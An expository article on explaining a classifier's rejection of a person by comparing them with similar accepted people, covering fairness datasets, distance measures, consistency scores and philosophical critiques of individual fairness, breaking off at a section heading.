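# Explaining a classifier's negative decision by comparing a person with similar people

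## Classifiers, rejected applicants and the people they are compared with

Banks, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or release before trial. A classifier is a program that sorts people into categories using recorded facts about them. When it rejects someone, one way to look for the reason is to find people it accepted who have nearly the same record, and see how the rejected person differs from them. Computer scientists have built several algorithms based on this comparison, some to explain the decision to the rejected person and others to find out whether it depended on something like race or sex. The same calculation often serves both purposes.

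*Identifying Reasons for Bias* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) illustrates the idea with six people from a US census survey. A classifier has predicted whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. A plus sign means that it predicted they do, which counts as acceptance, and a minus sign means that it predicted they don't, which counts as rejection.

| Person | Employer | Education | Race | Decision |
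|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected worker | Local government | Bachelor's degree | Black | − |
| Neighbour A | Private | Bachelor's degree | White | + |
| Neighbour B | Local government | High school | White | + |
| Neighbour C | Local government | Bachelor's degree | White | + |
| Neighbour D | Private | Master's degree | White | + |
| Neighbour E | Local government | Master's degree | White | + |

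The rejected worker has a bachelor's degree and a local-government job. So does neighbour C, who is white and whom the classifier accepted. The classifier also accepted neighbour B, who has less education, and three of the five accepted people work for local government, so neither education nor employer seems to explain the rejection. Race is the only column in which the rejected worker's entry matches none of the accepted people's. Waller and colleagues therefore read the table as showing that being Black contributed most to the rejection. Their algorithm, which weighs the differences from all five neighbours together, gives the same result.

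This is a natural reading, but it depends on information that the table leaves out. The survey data have 14 attributes per person, and the table shows three. If the classifier used only these three, neighbour C would settle the question, because C's record differs from the rejected worker's only in race. If the classifier also used age, occupation and weekly hours, it might have rejected the worker for working twenty hours a week. Neighbour D differs from the worker in every column shown, which is odd for one of the five most similar people in a large survey, unless D closely matches the worker on the missing columns or the rows are just meant as a clear example.

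All five neighbours are also white. About 86 percent of the complete records in the data belong to white people, so five people picked at random would all be white nearly half the time. The comparison includes no accepted Black person and no rejected white person, so anything else that the five share and the worker lacks fits the decisions as well as race does. There is also no column for actual income, so readers can't tell whether the prediction was correct, though even a correct prediction could depend on race.

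### The terms of the comparison

A *binary classifier* is a rule that assigns one of two outputs to a person's record. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 for the desirable outcome, such as a granted loan, and 0 for the negative one. An *attribute* is one recorded fact, such as education, and an *attribute-value pair* combines it with a particular person's value, such as (education, Bachelors). Explanations of a rejection usually need the pair, since "education" alone doesn't tell anyone whether they had too little of it or the wrong kind.

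A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which the law restricts unequal treatment. These attributes vary by country and setting; *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) names age, race and sex as protected categories in various domains of US law. A *proxy attribute* is a permitted attribute that carries information about a protected one. Zip codes are the usual example, because where people live can be a strong indicator of their ethnicity. For that reason, *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) rates "fairness through unawareness", the policy of leaving out the protected attribute, as too permissive.

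The *queried individual* is the person whose rejection needs explaining. Their *nearest neighbours* are the k people at the smallest distance from them, where the investigator chooses k (five in the table) and distance is some measure of how much two records differ. Together these people make up the *neighbourhood*. A neighbour who received the opposite decision, as all five did here, is an *unlike neighbour*.

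The *reference pool* is the set of people from whom the investigator draws a person's neighbours. For their experiments on the census data, Waller and colleagues used the 9,045 people whose records they had kept back from training, a fifth of the total. A different pool would have supplied different neighbours. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, point out that a score comparing someone with their neighbours can therefore change even though the classifier's prediction for that person stays the same. For example, an applicant may seem unfairly treated when compared with last year's applicants but not when compared with this year's.

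### Querying a classifier from outside

Querying a classifier means giving it a record and reading its decision. Making the table takes six queries, one per person. It doesn't require knowing the classifier's formula, its training data or the true incomes. Methods that work this way are *model-agnostic*, which means they apply to any classifier, however complicated, because they use only its inputs and outputs.

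Waller and colleagues used a logistic regression as the classifier in their experiments. This simple model multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds up the results, so they could have read the weight on race directly. They didn't use it because they wanted their method to also work on classifiers without readable weights. Ayoobi and colleagues later tried a related method on ChatGPT-4o, a language model that outsiders can query but whose internal workings they can't inspect.

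Working from outside the classifier requires someone to supply records of other people, which a rejected applicant rarely has. Waller and colleagues correctly say that their method doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which attributes are protected. This is useful, but the records must still include race for the method to identify it as a reason.

### Individual and group fairness

Most of this work rests on *individual fairness*, the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) made this principle precise, and *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) connects it with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Investigators of discrimination rely on a similar principle in situation testing, where they compare the outcomes of similar people inside and outside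 a protected group.

Dwork and colleagues let the classifier decide partly by chance, so that each person x has a probability M(x) of each outcome. They assume a distance d(x, y) that expresses how far two people differ for the task at hand, and then require that

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures the gap between the two sets of probabilities. With two outcomes, and the simplest choice of D, the gap is just the difference between the two chances of acceptance. So if two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and one has a 70 percent chance of a loan, the other's chance must lie between 60 and 80 percent.

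A classifier that outputs only yes or no will often break this rule. Its decisions for any two people differ by either 0 or 1, so the rule requires identical decisions for any two people less than distance 1 apart. But similar people will often fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision boundary. Zhao and Ng add that the rule identifies pairs of people, while an investigator often wants to know which person has cause for complaint. They instead compare each person with an average over the neighbourhood, which is a looser standard and more informative about one individual.

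All of this requires a distance, a measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would publicly propose one, and conceded that justifying it was among the hardest parts of their scheme. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) calls the similarity of two people essentially contested, meaning that reasonable theories of it differ.

*Group fairness* concerns averages. Its simplest version, *statistical parity*, requires a classifier to accept the same proportion of each group. A classifier can satisfy statistical parity and violate individual fairness, or the reverse. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority that makes up a tenth of the population. Nine in ten of its members have low credit scores, as does an equal number of people in the majority. A lender that shows one loan to all the low scorers and a better one to all the high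 scorers treats similar people alike, yet 90 percent of the minority and only 10 percent of the majority see the worse offer. By contrast, a firm can satisfy parity by interviewing the right proportion of minority candidates while deliberately choosing the weakest of them, which is plainly unfair to the strong ones. Binns describes an employer that adjusts its model to even out interview invitations between the sexes. A man who is denied an interview can then point to women with very similar qualifications who got one. Binns argues that such conflicts come from applying the measures bluntly, without asking where the unfairness in a given setting comes from, and not from a deeper disagreement between principles.

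### Different treatment, its reasons and its fairness

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the classifier treated a person differently from similar people, which attributes account for the difference, and whether it is unfair for the decision to depend on those attributes.

Once someone has decided who counts as similar, they can look up the decisions to see whether the treatment differed. The worker in the table was treated differently from all five neighbours. That alone doesn't show that the worker was wronged. If the worker had left school at fourteen and all five neighbours held degrees, the decisions would still differ, but few people would object. Equal treatment doesn't show that the classifier is fair, either. If it rejects every woman, and a rejected woman's nearest neighbours are all women, her decision matches theirs and the comparison doesn't detect the discrimination.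 Waller and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of individual fairness itself.

Saying which attributes account for the difference is harder, and most of the algorithms are attempts at it. It is easy to list the columns in which a rejected person differs from the accepted ones, but those differences may not explain the decision. The classifier may have given a column no weight, or never had it as an input. For example, an investigator's records can include race when the classifier's inputs do not, and race can then correlate perfectly with decisions that the classifier made from zip codes.

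Querying a classifier cannot establish whether the dependence is unfair. Dwork and colleagues describe two groups with different customs. In one, the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance; in the other, the reverse is true. An organisation that looks for talent by selecting economics students will pick the wrong members of the first group, even if it accepts both groups at equal rates and ignores group membership. An algorithm could correctly identify field of study as the reason for a rejection, but whether that reason was fair depends on facts about the two groups that are not in any individual's record. Waller and colleagues do not address this gap when they report their experiments. They treat a value of sex or race among the top contributors to a rejection as bias against that person, without further argument.

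### The datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues reviewed 558 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and Bank Marketing in 19. The same three datasets are still used, for example to test the classifier in O'Neill and Costello's *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026).

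The six people in the table come from *Adult*, a dataset of 48,842 respondents to the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey of March 1994. It includes attributes such as age, sex, race, education and occupation, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

The *Bank Marketing* dataset holds 45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaigns, which began in 2008. The task is to predict who signed up for a term deposit, a savings product that locks money away for a fixed period. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) treats age and marital status as the dataset's protected attributes.

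The *COMPAS* dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled data on people the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, to audit the tool for racial bias. The records include criminal histories and the tool's scores, but the usual task is to predict whether police arrested the person again within two years.

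These are research benchmarks. Apart from the score column in COMPAS, they don't record the decisions of any system suspected of discrimination. Researchers typically train their own classifier on part of the data, label one of its predictions "acceptance", and then look for bias in that classifier. The people in Adult didn't apply for anything. The Black worker in the table, for example, answered a survey in 1994, and a model predicted a low income for them. Likewise, Ayoobi and colleagues report bias against African-American defendants in a logistic regression that they trained on the COMPAS data, not in the commercial tool.

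The choice of task also affects what a study can find. Ding and colleagues found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Most Black people and most women in Adult therefore have the negative label before any classifier is trained, and a classifier trained to match those labels can gain accuracy by using race and sex, or features correlated with them.

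In the Bank Marketing dataset, it isn't clear which prediction is favorable to the customer. Waller and colleagues count *not* subscribing as the positive outcome, so a "rejected" customer in their experiments is one the classifier predicts will subscribe. They also put everyone under 25 or over 60 into a single protected group, whereas *FairRF* (2026) divides customers into young and old at 25, so a finding of age bias means something different in each paper.

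*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes an error in the two-year COMPAS files. ProPublica applied a cutoff date to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, which makes reoffending look more common than it was. Even without this error, an arrest is an imperfect sign of an offence, and it depends on where the police patrol. Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards sweeping claims about the real world based on experiments with these benchmarks.

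Researchers can plant a bias in a classifier and test whether an explanation method finds it, which is seldom possible with real decisions. Ayoobi and colleagues, for instance, wrote a classifier that rejects every woman in the Adult dataset and accepts everyone else, so they knew the right answer beforehand.

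## Which people count as similar, and when an outcome is out of line with theirs

Small changes to the formula for distance can change which people count as a rejected person's neighbours. Suppose a bank's classifier has rejected a 34-year-old, and an investigator has the records of five other applicants.

| Person | Age | Weekly hours | Education | Employer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
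| Queried individual | 34 | 40 | Bachelor's | Private | − |
| Ana | 36 | 40 | Bachelor's | Private | + |
| Ben | 26 | 40 | Bachelor's | Private | − |
| Carl | 34 | 40 | High school | Private | − |
| Dora | 54 | 30 | Bachelor's | Private | + |
| Eli | 35 | 45 | Bachelor's | Local government | + |

### Two ways to measure distance

*Hamming distance* is the number of attributes on which two records differ. The queried individual and Eli differ in age, hours and employer, so their Hamming distance is 3. The distance is easy to compute and explain, but it ignores how large each difference is. Eli's one extra year of age counts as much as forty extra years would, and as much as his different employer.

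*Gower's distance*, which the statistician John Gower proposed in 1971, handles a mix of numbers and categories. For a number, it divides the gap between two people by the attribute's range in the pool. For a category, it uses 0 if the values match and 1 if they don't. The distance is the average of the results. If ages run from 20 to 70 and weekly hours from 10 to 60, both ranges are 50, and Eli's distance from the queried individual is

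(1/50 + 5/50 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.28.

Almost all of this comes from the employer. A different employer adds as much as a fifty-year age gap, which few people would defend. So a formula without explicit weights still contains a judgement about how much each attribute matters. Luong and colleagues' early algorithm for situation testing adds up differences in much the same way. Lenders (2024) objects in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* that the algorithm lets a minor attribute count as much as a decisive one.

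### Bins, weights, k and the pool

The next table gives each person's distance from the queried individual under four formulas. The second formula groups ages into ten-year bands (25–34, 35–44 and so on) before counting differences. The fourth is Gower's distance with age counted three times.

| Person | Hamming | Hamming, age bands | Gower | Gower, age × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
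| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Carl | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Dora | 2 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Eli | 3 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Binning makes Ben, who is eight years younger, a perfect match, while Ana, who is two years older, falls into the next band. With bands of 20–29 and 30–39, Ana would be the match and Ben would fall into a different band. Famiani, Peiretti and Pensa (2024), whose method in *Interpretable Fair Distance Learning for Categorical Data* needs numbers sorted into bins, warn that binning can itself introduce bias.

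The weights on features also affect which people count as similar. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours by Gower's distance are Ana, Ben and Dora, of whom two were accepted and one was rejected. If the weight on age is tripled, Carl replaces Dora, leaving one accepted and two rejected, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

A small k makes the result depend on one or two people who may be unusual, while a large k brings in people who aren't very similar. With k = 1, the only neighbour is Ana, whom the bank accepted, so the rejection looks strange, but k = 2 adds Ben, whom the bank rejected. Lenders suggests predicting the decision for each member of the privileged group from their neighbours in that group, and keeping whichever k (10, 20, 30 or 40) predicts best. This assumes that decisions about the privileged group were unbiased. It also finds the k that works best on average, which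 may not suit someone with an uncommon record.

The pool determines who can count as similar. If Ana's record were missing, the three nearest people by Gower's distance would be Ben, Dora and Carl, two of whom the bank rejected. The pool also usually supplies the ranges used to scale differences. One new applicant aged 95 would stretch the age range from 50 years to 75 and shrink every scaled age difference by a third.

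Lenders restricts the pool further, to people from the privileged group, because situation testing compares a woman with similar men, not with other women. Lenders acknowledges a drawback. Suppose an employer makes offers to 80 percent of equally capable men and 80 percent of equally capable women. Each woman without an offer will then have mostly successful male neighbours and will seem to be a victim of discrimination, although men were rejected at the same rate. Lenders therefore flags a woman only if her score is higher than those of nearly all rejected men.

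Some people have no close neighbours. Zhao and Ng count anyone within a fixed distance as a neighbour, instead of taking the k nearest people. At their chosen cutoff, 1.5 percent of the people they tested in the Adult dataset had no neighbour but themselves, as did a quarter in a dataset of 481 heart attack patients. Such a person automatically scores as perfectly in line, and Zhao and Ng warn against reading that as fair treatment. Taking the k nearest people ensures that everyone has neighbours, but those neighbours may be far away.

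### Whether the distance should include protected attributes

If the distance includes race, people of another race count as less similar. A rejected Black applicant's neighbours will then tend to be Black, and the comparison can miss discrimination against all of them. Famiani and colleagues give an example with sixteen invented job applicants, in which a man with medium experience applied for a full-time job as a cybersecurity analyst and got it. A woman with the same entries in every column except gender didn't. A distance that includes gender ranks a male data scientist, who was also successful, as more similar to the man than she is, and so misses the most informative comparison in the table.

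The argument for including protected attributes is that the same value can mean different things in different groups. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, describes a university that counts a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 as similar to a Black applicant with 1250, because the test may be biased and Black applicants have typically had less access to test preparation. The distance can make this correction only if it includes race. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, similarly let attributes have different weights in each group.

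But a distance that includes race can also excuse discrimination. Fleisher imagines a second university whose classifier prefers white applicants. The preference accurately reflects applicants' chances of success, because racism on campus and in the job market makes it harder for Black students to succeed. If the distance treats race as a relevant difference for that reason, white and Black applicants with equal records no longer count as similar, and the classifier can treat them differently without breaking the rule.

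Fleisher draws a general argument from this pair of cases. To apply individual fairness, someone must first supply a measure of distance between people that includes the differences that may fairly affect the decision and leaves out the rest. Choosing those differences already requires judgements about what is fair, so "treat similar people similarly" can't be a definition of fairness. Philosophers had raised the same complaint against the maxim "treat like cases alike" by the 1960s.

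Defenders of the rule can accept most of this. Once people have agreed on how to measure distance, they can still use the rule to find where a classifier departs from what they agreed, and Fleisher also thinks the rule is useful for this.

To find out whether a classifier's decisions depended on race, it is usually best to leave race out of the distance measure but keep it in the records, so that the investigator can see whether otherwise similar people of different races got different decisions. Zhao and Ng also use the protected attribute to find the combinations of other attributes on which the groups differ most, and remove those combinations before measuring distance. This reduces the influence of proxies, but it can also remove legitimate differences between groups.

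### Learning the distance from data

Choosing weights by hand is hard to justify, so several researchers have tried to learn them. Their methods learn from different sources, so they can pick up different biases.

**From past decisions.** Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, learn a weight wᵢ for each attribute in

d(x, y) = √(Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²).

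They want people with the same decision to be close together and people with different decisions to be far apart. For each attribute, let Sᵢ be the average squared gap between two people with the same decision, and Dᵢ the average squared gap between two people with different decisions. Lenders and Calders compute both averages among men and among women separately, and add the results. They then choose the weights that minimise

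Σ wᵢ(Sᵢ − Dᵢ) + λ Σ wᵢ²,

where λ sets a penalty that keeps weights small. If no weight may be negative, the solution is wᵢ = (Dᵢ − Sᵢ)/2λ, or zero if that is negative. An attribute gets a large weight if it separates accepted people from rejected ones.

Computing the averages separately for each sex prevents attributes like height from getting weight only because they correlate with sex. If an employer favours men, the people it accepts are taller on average than those it rejects, so height seems relevant in the full data. Among women alone, height is unrelated to the decision, so Sᵢ and Dᵢ are equal and the weight is zero. Lenders proves that the weight is zero for any attribute related to the decision only through the protected attribute.

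Another weakness of the formula, which Lenders does not discuss, is that it sets each weight independently of the others. If the data include both a person's degree and their years of schooling, each gets a full weight, so education counts twice.

Lenders and Calders tested the method on simulated employees whose wages depended on skill and working hours. They changed some women's wages from high to low, and added one, four or seven attributes that varied with sex but had no effect on wages. The learned distance was better than earlier distances at detecting the altered wages, especially with several irrelevant attributes. More attributes still made it harder to find people who were similar in every relevant way.

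On the Adult data nobody knows which low incomes resulted from discrimination, so Lenders looked at individual people's nearest neighbours instead. One person had a doctorate and worked for the government. With equal weights, six of the ten nearest neighbours had doctorates and all ten worked for the government. With learned weights, all ten had doctorates but only four worked for the government. Another person had $5,455 in capital gains, which are strongly related to income in these data. The neighbours' average was $1,956 with equal weights and $5,092 with learned ones.

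Because this distance is based on past decisions, it reflects the decision-maker's own criteria. Suppose a classifier penalises part-time work, which more women than men do. Part-time work then predicts rejection among both men and women, so it gets a large weight in the distance. A rejected part-time woman's nearest neighbours will be part-time men, whom the classifier also rejected, and her treatment will look normal. This method can't show whether part-time work should have counted. Zhang and colleagues instead use a causal model to select the attributes, but this requires a model that people trust.

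Similarity can be learned from human judgements. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) used the answers of 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each rated how likely 200 defendants from the COMPAS data were to commit another crime within two years, on a five-point scale. Two of the three learning algorithms treated defendants with equal ratings as similar. The third used relative comparisons, treating a defendant rated 2, for example, as more similar to one rated 3 than to one rated 5.

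The learned distances predicted a defendant's rating from their neighbours only slightly better than ordinary straight-line distance did, but they were clearly better at judging which of two defendants was closer to a third. In a separate test on the COMPAS tool's own scores, the error rate for such comparisons fell from 31–40 percent to 29–38 percent. This improvement was about the size of the variation between repeated runs, though Wang and colleagues call it a large margin.

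The larger problem is that the raters were asked to predict reoffending, not to judge who was similar, and they saw the defendants' demographic details as they did so. If most of them thought young men more dangerous than the evidence warranted, the distance learned from their ratings would put young men close to other people with high ratings. The raters answered a separate question about bail correctly about 62 percent of the time.

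Researchers who rely on human judges hope that errors will cancel out over many people. Fleisher replies that averaging removes only errors that vary from one judge to the next, so a bias the judges share remains however many of them there are. Psychologists have found much evidence of shared biases about race and gender. These biases needn't be unconscious for the argument to hold, since prejudice that people hide would affect the distance between people in the same way. Fleisher would still have researchers ask people, because ethics has no other starting point, but he proposes checking the results against group statistics, which can reveal a bias that no single comparison shows.

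**From patterns among the attributes.** Hamming and Gower distance treat any two categories as equally different, so a bachelor's degree is as far from a master's as from a high school diploma. Famiani and colleagues build on a method called DILCA, which measures how differently two values are distributed across the values of other attributes. Suppose that among professionals 40 percent have a bachelor's degree, 30 percent a master's and 10 percent only a diploma, and that among manual workers the figures are 10, 5 and 60 percent. The distance between a bachelor's and a master's is then

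√((0.10² + 0.05²)/2) ≈ 0.08,

and between a bachelor's and a diploma it is √((0.30² + 0.50²)/2) ≈ 0.41.

DILCA uses neither past decisions nor human ratings, and anyone can trace a distance back to the percentages behind it. But those percentages reflect existing social patterns, so if women rarely hold certain jobs, the distances between job titles will partly measure the share of women in each job. FairDILCA, Famiani and colleagues' version, therefore favors comparison attributes that carry little information about the protected one. A setting called α controls the strength of this preference. When comparing education levels, for example, the method at maximum α selects attributes only for being unrelated to gender, even if they carry no information about education. In tests on Adult and two other datasets, FairDILCA generally led to fairer predictions than DILCA with little loss of accuracy.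 It handles one protected attribute at a time, so it can't yet correct for race and sex together.

### Consistency with the neighbours

Once the investigator has a neighbourhood, they can check whether the queried individual's decision is out of line with it. Write ŷ for the person's decision (1 for accepted and 0 for rejected) and ŷⱼ for the decision on neighbour j. The person's *consistency* is

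c = 1 − |ŷ − (1/k) Σ ŷⱼ|,

or one minus the gap between their decision and the neighbours' average. For yes-or-no decisions, this is just the share of neighbours who got the same decision. In the invented example, Gower's distance with k = 3 selects Ana, Ben and Dora. Their average is 2/3, so the queried individual's consistency is 1/3. Hamming distance selects Ana, Ben and Carl, and the consistency is 2/3. An investigator who flags anyone below one half would flag this person under one distance and not under the other.

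Zemel and colleagues averaged this measure over everyone to judge a whole classifier. Their printed formula has a mistake. It subtracts the sum of the neighbours' decisions before dividing by k, so an accepted person with five accepted neighbours would score 0.2 instead of 1. AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness, uses the correct formula, with five neighbours by default.

An average can hide how inconsistency is spread. If eight of ten people have a consistency of 1 and two have 0.2, the average is 0.84. It is also 0.84 if eight have 0.8 and two have 1, but then nobody is badly out of line. In *Beyond Consistency* (2025), Waller and colleagues proposed two measures that distinguish these cases. Zhao and Ng restate and apply them. The *Proportional Consistency Score* is the share of people whose consistency reaches a threshold, such as 0.5. It is 0.8 in the first case and 1 in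 the second. *Balanced Conditioned Consistency* is the average consistency with everyone below the threshold counted as zero. It is 0.8 in the first case and 0.84 in the second.

Zhao and Ng computed these measures for a small neural network trained on Adult. With k = 5, average consistency was 0.89 and the proportional score was 0.91, so about 9 percent of people had a decision that most of their neighbours didn't share. With k = 15, average consistency fell to 0.87. The proportional score rose to 0.92 at k = 10, then fell to 0.90 at k = 15. The rise probably comes from the 0.5 threshold, since a person needs three of five neighbours with the same decision to reach it when k = 5, but only five of ten when k = 10.

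Waller and colleagues also built ICX, a dashboard for examining such choices. According to PyPI's *Individual Consistency eXplorer (icx) Python Package*, users can upload a dataset with its decisions, set how the program groups attributes into categories and measures the distance between values, and see five measures of consistency. They can also select a person and read the records of the most similar people. This makes it practical to check whether someone's low score persists under another reasonable way of measuring distance.

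### Comparing probabilities instead of decisions

Many classifiers compute a probability first and then apply a cutoff, usually 0.5. Consistency uses only the final decision. If an applicant has a probability of 0.49 and all their neighbours have 0.51, their consistency is 0, although the classifier rated them almost equally. Zhao and Ng therefore compare the probabilities. Their *residual* for person i is

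rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ),

where f is the probability and the weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1, with closer neighbours weighted more. The further the residual is from zero in either direction, the more the person is out of line. In the example it would be only about −0.02.

The residual can miss large differences in how the classifier treats similar people. If a person's probability is 0.5 and their two neighbours have 0 and 1, the neighbours average 0.5 and the residual is zero. This can't happen with consistency, because each decision is either 0 or 1, so any neighbours who disagree with it differ in the same direction and their differences can't cancel out. Zhao and Ng link the residual to the rule of Dwork and colleagues by proving that if the probabilities of any two people within distance τ differ by at most c times their distance, no residual can be larger than cτ. The reverse doesn't hold,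 as the example with 0 and 1 shows.

Consistency and the residual often give different results for the same person. On Adult, the correlation between their rankings of people was below 0.3 with k = 5, and on COMPAS it was about zero. In one of Zhao and Ng's examples, a person in Adult had a probability of 0.9999 and the same decision as all five neighbours. Their consistency was therefore perfect, but their residual was larger than those of 99.7 percent of the people tested. Another person had a probability of 0.04 and the opposite decision to all five neighbours, but one of the smallest residuals in the data.

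Zhao and Ng's explanation for the second kind of case, that similar probabilities fall on either side of the cutoff, can't be right for this person. A probability of 0.04 is far below the cutoff of 0.5, and the five neighbours must all have been above it. The two measures probably gave different results because they used different neighbourhoods. Consistency used the five nearest people, while the residual used everyone within distance 5, which on Adult means several hundred people on average. The residual also weighted those people almost equally, because with Zhao and Ng's settings someone at the edge of the neighbourhood counts 97.5 percent as much as an identical person. So this person was out of line with the closest five people but in line with the wider group, and an investigator would want to know both.

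Zhao and Ng warn that both scores also depend on the reference pool. For a single new applicant, they suggest keeping the pool, the distance and the cutoff fixed, but the score would still depend on who the investigator chose to include.

Zhao and Ng also trained classifiers to keep residuals small. On COMPAS, the strongest setting raised average consistency from 0.88 to 0.99, but it lowered the chance that the classifier ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender from 67 to 62 percent, where guessing gives 50. The average difference between neighbours' probabilities shrank by two thirds, so part of the improvement in consistency came from giving people more similar predictions.

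### When everyone similar gets rejected alike

Fleisher gives the extreme case of a college admissions system that rejects every applicant. Every applicant's consistency is 1 and every residual is zero. He argues that this system treats similar people similarly, since it treats everyone the same, yet is unfair to the applicants who would have done well at college. Similar treatment is therefore at best necessary for fairness, not sufficient.

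A defender could deny the third step and say that the system is harmful or unjust, but not unfair. Fleisher answers that influential theories don't separate justice from fairness, and that if a capable applicant called the rejection unfair, nobody would correct them. Even if the defender is right about the word "unfair", a test that a harmful or unjust system passes shouldn't have priority over other tests.

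Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, gives the defender a better reply. Rejecting everyone need not be discrimination, because no group does worse than another on account of its membership. Such a policy would also be useless to any college that needs students. An investigator looking for discrimination therefore has less reason to worry about universal rejection than about a classifier that rejects only women, though the latter can score just as well.

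Räz also shows how a classifier can harm one group while still satisfying individual fairness. Scores that satisfy individual fairness will still do so after any change that never widens the gap between two people's scores. For example, a bank could lower every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, and subtract 0.1 from every score above 0.5. Applicants with 0.42, 0.49 and 0.60 would then have 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50. If the bank accepts people from 0.45 upwards, the applicant who had 0.49 loses the loan and the one who had 0.60 keeps it. If one ethnic group is concentrated just below 0.5, that group bears most of the losses. Räz shows that the order of applicants can also change. Someone with 0.6 can swap places with someone who had 0.5, as long as the scores around them shift to match.

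The best defense of individual fairness is that it was never meant to work alone. Comparing acceptance rates would reveal the losses in Räz's example, and checking accuracy would reveal the reversed order. This is a good defense, but anyone who uses it must give up the claim that treating similar people similarly captures what fairness is.

Räz's other objection is that, with enough attributes, every person is far from every other, so a rule that restricts only the treatment of similar people restricts almost nothing. Taking the k nearest neighbours always produces a comparison, but in such data the neighbours may not be similar to the person. An investigator should therefore report how far away the neighbours are as well as what happened to them.

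Fleisher's last argument is that some values can't be measured on one scale. Suppose an admissions officer can't choose between a gifted violinist and a gifted chemist. If the two were exactly equal in merit, adding ten points to the violinist's test score should settle the choice. Often it wouldn't, which suggests that the officer isn't comparing amounts of a single thing. A distance between applicants still has to express all such differences as one number. An investigator can partly avoid this problem by comparing violinists only with other musicians, but that leaves fewer people for the comparison.

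These objections affect what we can establish from a finite set of records. If the distance is agreed, one pair of people is enough to show that a classifier breaks Dwork and colleagues' rule. In one of Fleisher's examples, two college applicants are at distance 0.01 but have scores of 0.9 and 0.7, which breaks the rule whatever further data we collect. Checking more pairs cannot prove that the classifier always follows the rule, because the next pair might break it. A low consistency score is weaker evidence than a pair that breaks the rule, since it can result from a cutoff that happens to fall between similar people.

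## Reading a reason from one neighbour who was accepted

In the invented loan example, the queried individual is 34 and Ana is 36. Their hours, education and employer are the same, but the bank's classifier accepted Ana and rejected the queried individual. The natural conclusion is that age made the difference. It rests on three premises:

1. The classifier rejected the queried individual and accepted Ana.
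2. Their records match on every attribute the classifier uses, except age.
3. The classifier is deterministic, so it always gives the same decision on the same record.

If all three are true, the classifier would have accepted the queried individual if their recorded age had been 36, because their record would then have been identical to Ana's. This holds for any deterministic classifier.

The conclusion is narrower than "age was the reason". It doesn't imply that 35 would have been too young, that age matters for anyone else, or that nothing else could have reversed the decision. Premise 2 is false if the investigator's table leaves out something the classifier uses, such as debts. Premise 3 is false if the classifier decides partly by chance, and the argument also fails if the bank retrained its classifier between the two applications.

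When several attributes differ, we can no longer use this argument to single one out. Eli, whom the bank also accepted, differs from the queried individual in age, hours and employer. Changing all three would reverse the decision, but changing one or two might be enough. That leaves seven possible sets of attributes, all consistent with the decisions on these two people.

### Copying the neighbour's values

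An investigator who can query the classifier can find out which it is by copying Eli's values into the queried individual's record, one at a time and then in combinations, and noting which copies reverse the decision.

Suppose the classifier gives two points for being at least 36, one for working at least 45 hours a week and one for a local-government job, and accepts anyone with two points or more. This rule fits all six decisions in the example. The investigator, who doesn't know the rule, gets these results:

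| Copied from Eli | Age | Weekly hours | Employer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 | 40 | Private | − |
| Age | 35 | 40 | Private | − |
| Hours | 34 | 45 | Private | − |
| Employer | 34 | 40 | Local government | − |
| Age and hours | 35 | 45 | Private | − |
| Age and employer | 35 | 40 | Local government | − |
| Hours and employer | 34 | 45 | Local government | + |
| All three | 35 | 45 | Local government | + |

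Copying any one of the three attributes from the neighbour doesn't reverse the decision. Copying hours and employer together does, and copying age as well makes no further difference. An investigator who tested the attributes only one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. Even a simple classifier can produce one. Here each attribute adds a fixed number of points, and the interaction comes entirely from the cutoff.

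Copying values in the other direction, from the queried individual into Eli's record, also helps. Eli loses the loan if his hours drop to 40 or if his employer becomes private, but keeps it if his age becomes 34. Three queries are therefore enough to identify both attributes. This reverse test has the opposite weakness. If either of two attributes would have secured the loan by itself, Eli keeps the loan when only one is changed, so neither seems to matter.

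Testing every combination of n differing attributes takes 2ⁿ − 2 queries, because the investigator already knows the results of copying none and all of the neighbour's values. That is 6 queries for three attributes and 16,382 for fourteen. A bank could run 16,382 queries on its own classifier in moments, but a rejected applicant could not. Testing every combination of 77 attributes would take too many queries for anyone to run.

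### Nearest unlike neighbours

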